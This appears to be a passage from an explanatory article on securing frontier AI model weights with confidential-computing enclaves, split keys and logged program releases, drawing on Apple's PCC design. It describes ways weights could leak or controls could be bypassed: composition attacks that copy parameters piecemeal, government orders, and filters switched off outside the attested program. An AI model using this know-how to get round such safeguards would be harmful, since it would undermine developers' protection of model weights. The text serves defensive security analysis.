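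The draft reduces the load by moving most experiments out of the enclave. The protected model can write an experimental plan, and a less capable model can carry it out elsewhere under looser rules. This suits research on how to train the next model, but not research on the protected model's internal calculations, which requires access to the weights. Anthropic has tested how much such restrictions would slow its own work but has not published a figure.

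Permitted research can also leak the weights gradually. A tool that displays 1,000 parameters at a time would copy a trillion-parameter model in a billion runs. Thiergart and colleagues call the general problem a composition attack, in which someone combines operations that are each allowed. They suggest that a chip could accept operations only in an approved order, or run them in larger blocks that reviewers have checked as a whole. Both methods are easier to apply to a service that repeats the same calculation than to research, where the calculation keeps changing.

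No developer has announced a system that satisfies all three premises. The second looks the most achievable, because threshold keys are old and well understood. The first requires hardware that developers cannot yet buy, and the third may reduce speed more than a company racing its competitors will accept.

### A government that only wants to use the model

A government may not need to possess a model's weights to use it for classified work. In its February report, Anthropic described Claude Gov, a version of its model that has extra training for national security work and refuses fewer requests. It runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and its users need at least a Secret clearance. Anthropic did not monitor their use, so it may know little about what they do with the model.

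Even if the weights were locked, a government could order the developer to give its agencies priority, reserve computing capacity for them or stop serving someone else. These orders would leave the approved program running, so the key holders would have nothing to approve or refuse.

A government might also demand a less restricted model, which doesn't always require different weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 adds broader filters that block dangerous requests. If the filters run outside the protected program, the developer can turn them off for a chosen customer without asking the key holders. If they run inside it, removing them changes the program's measurement, and the key holders can refuse to approve the new version.

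In Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department over the company's restrictions on Claude, a split key would have given Anthropic another way to refuse only if the restrictions were part of what the key holders had to approve.

### What carries over from PCC

PCC's restrictions on the running server would also work well for protecting model weights. Without a remote shell or debugger, an engineer cannot copy readable weights out of a server's memory, and a fixed list of permitted programs stops an intruder from adding a copying tool. Both restrictions are easiest to apply to servers that only answer requests, which are also the most numerous.

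PCC's practice of deleting data would only partly protect model weights. PCC can create new disk keys at every restart because nobody needs the old data. A server can erase weights from its memory when it shuts down, but it needs them again when it restarts, so the key that decrypts them must always exist somewhere else, where a thief could steal it or a court could demand it.

User anonymity does nothing for the weights and may make them harder to protect. A compromised PCC node exposes only the requests that happen to arrive there. With weights, every group of servers that runs the model holds all of it, so the first success is complete. If each of 10,000 groups had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a successful attack in a year, the chance of losing the weights would be

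1 − 0.99999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%

Adding servers makes a PCC user safer and the developer's weights less safe.

Anonymity also hides people who use a model's answers to copy it. The developer has to link thousands of harmless-looking requests to recognise them as one campaign. PCC's rules would forbid keeping data for 30 days, which Anthropic is moving towards for its most capable models so that it can detect misuse spread over many requests.

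Logged releases could make P a public record instead of a private setting. The key holders would release their shares only to programs in an append-only log, so a developer under orders could not add a copying program without leaving a record of it. This is practical for the program that serves the model, which contains no secrets, but research and training software may reveal the methods that RAND wants developers to protect. The developer could log only the hashes of those programs, but then outsiders could not tell a program that trains the model from one that copies it.
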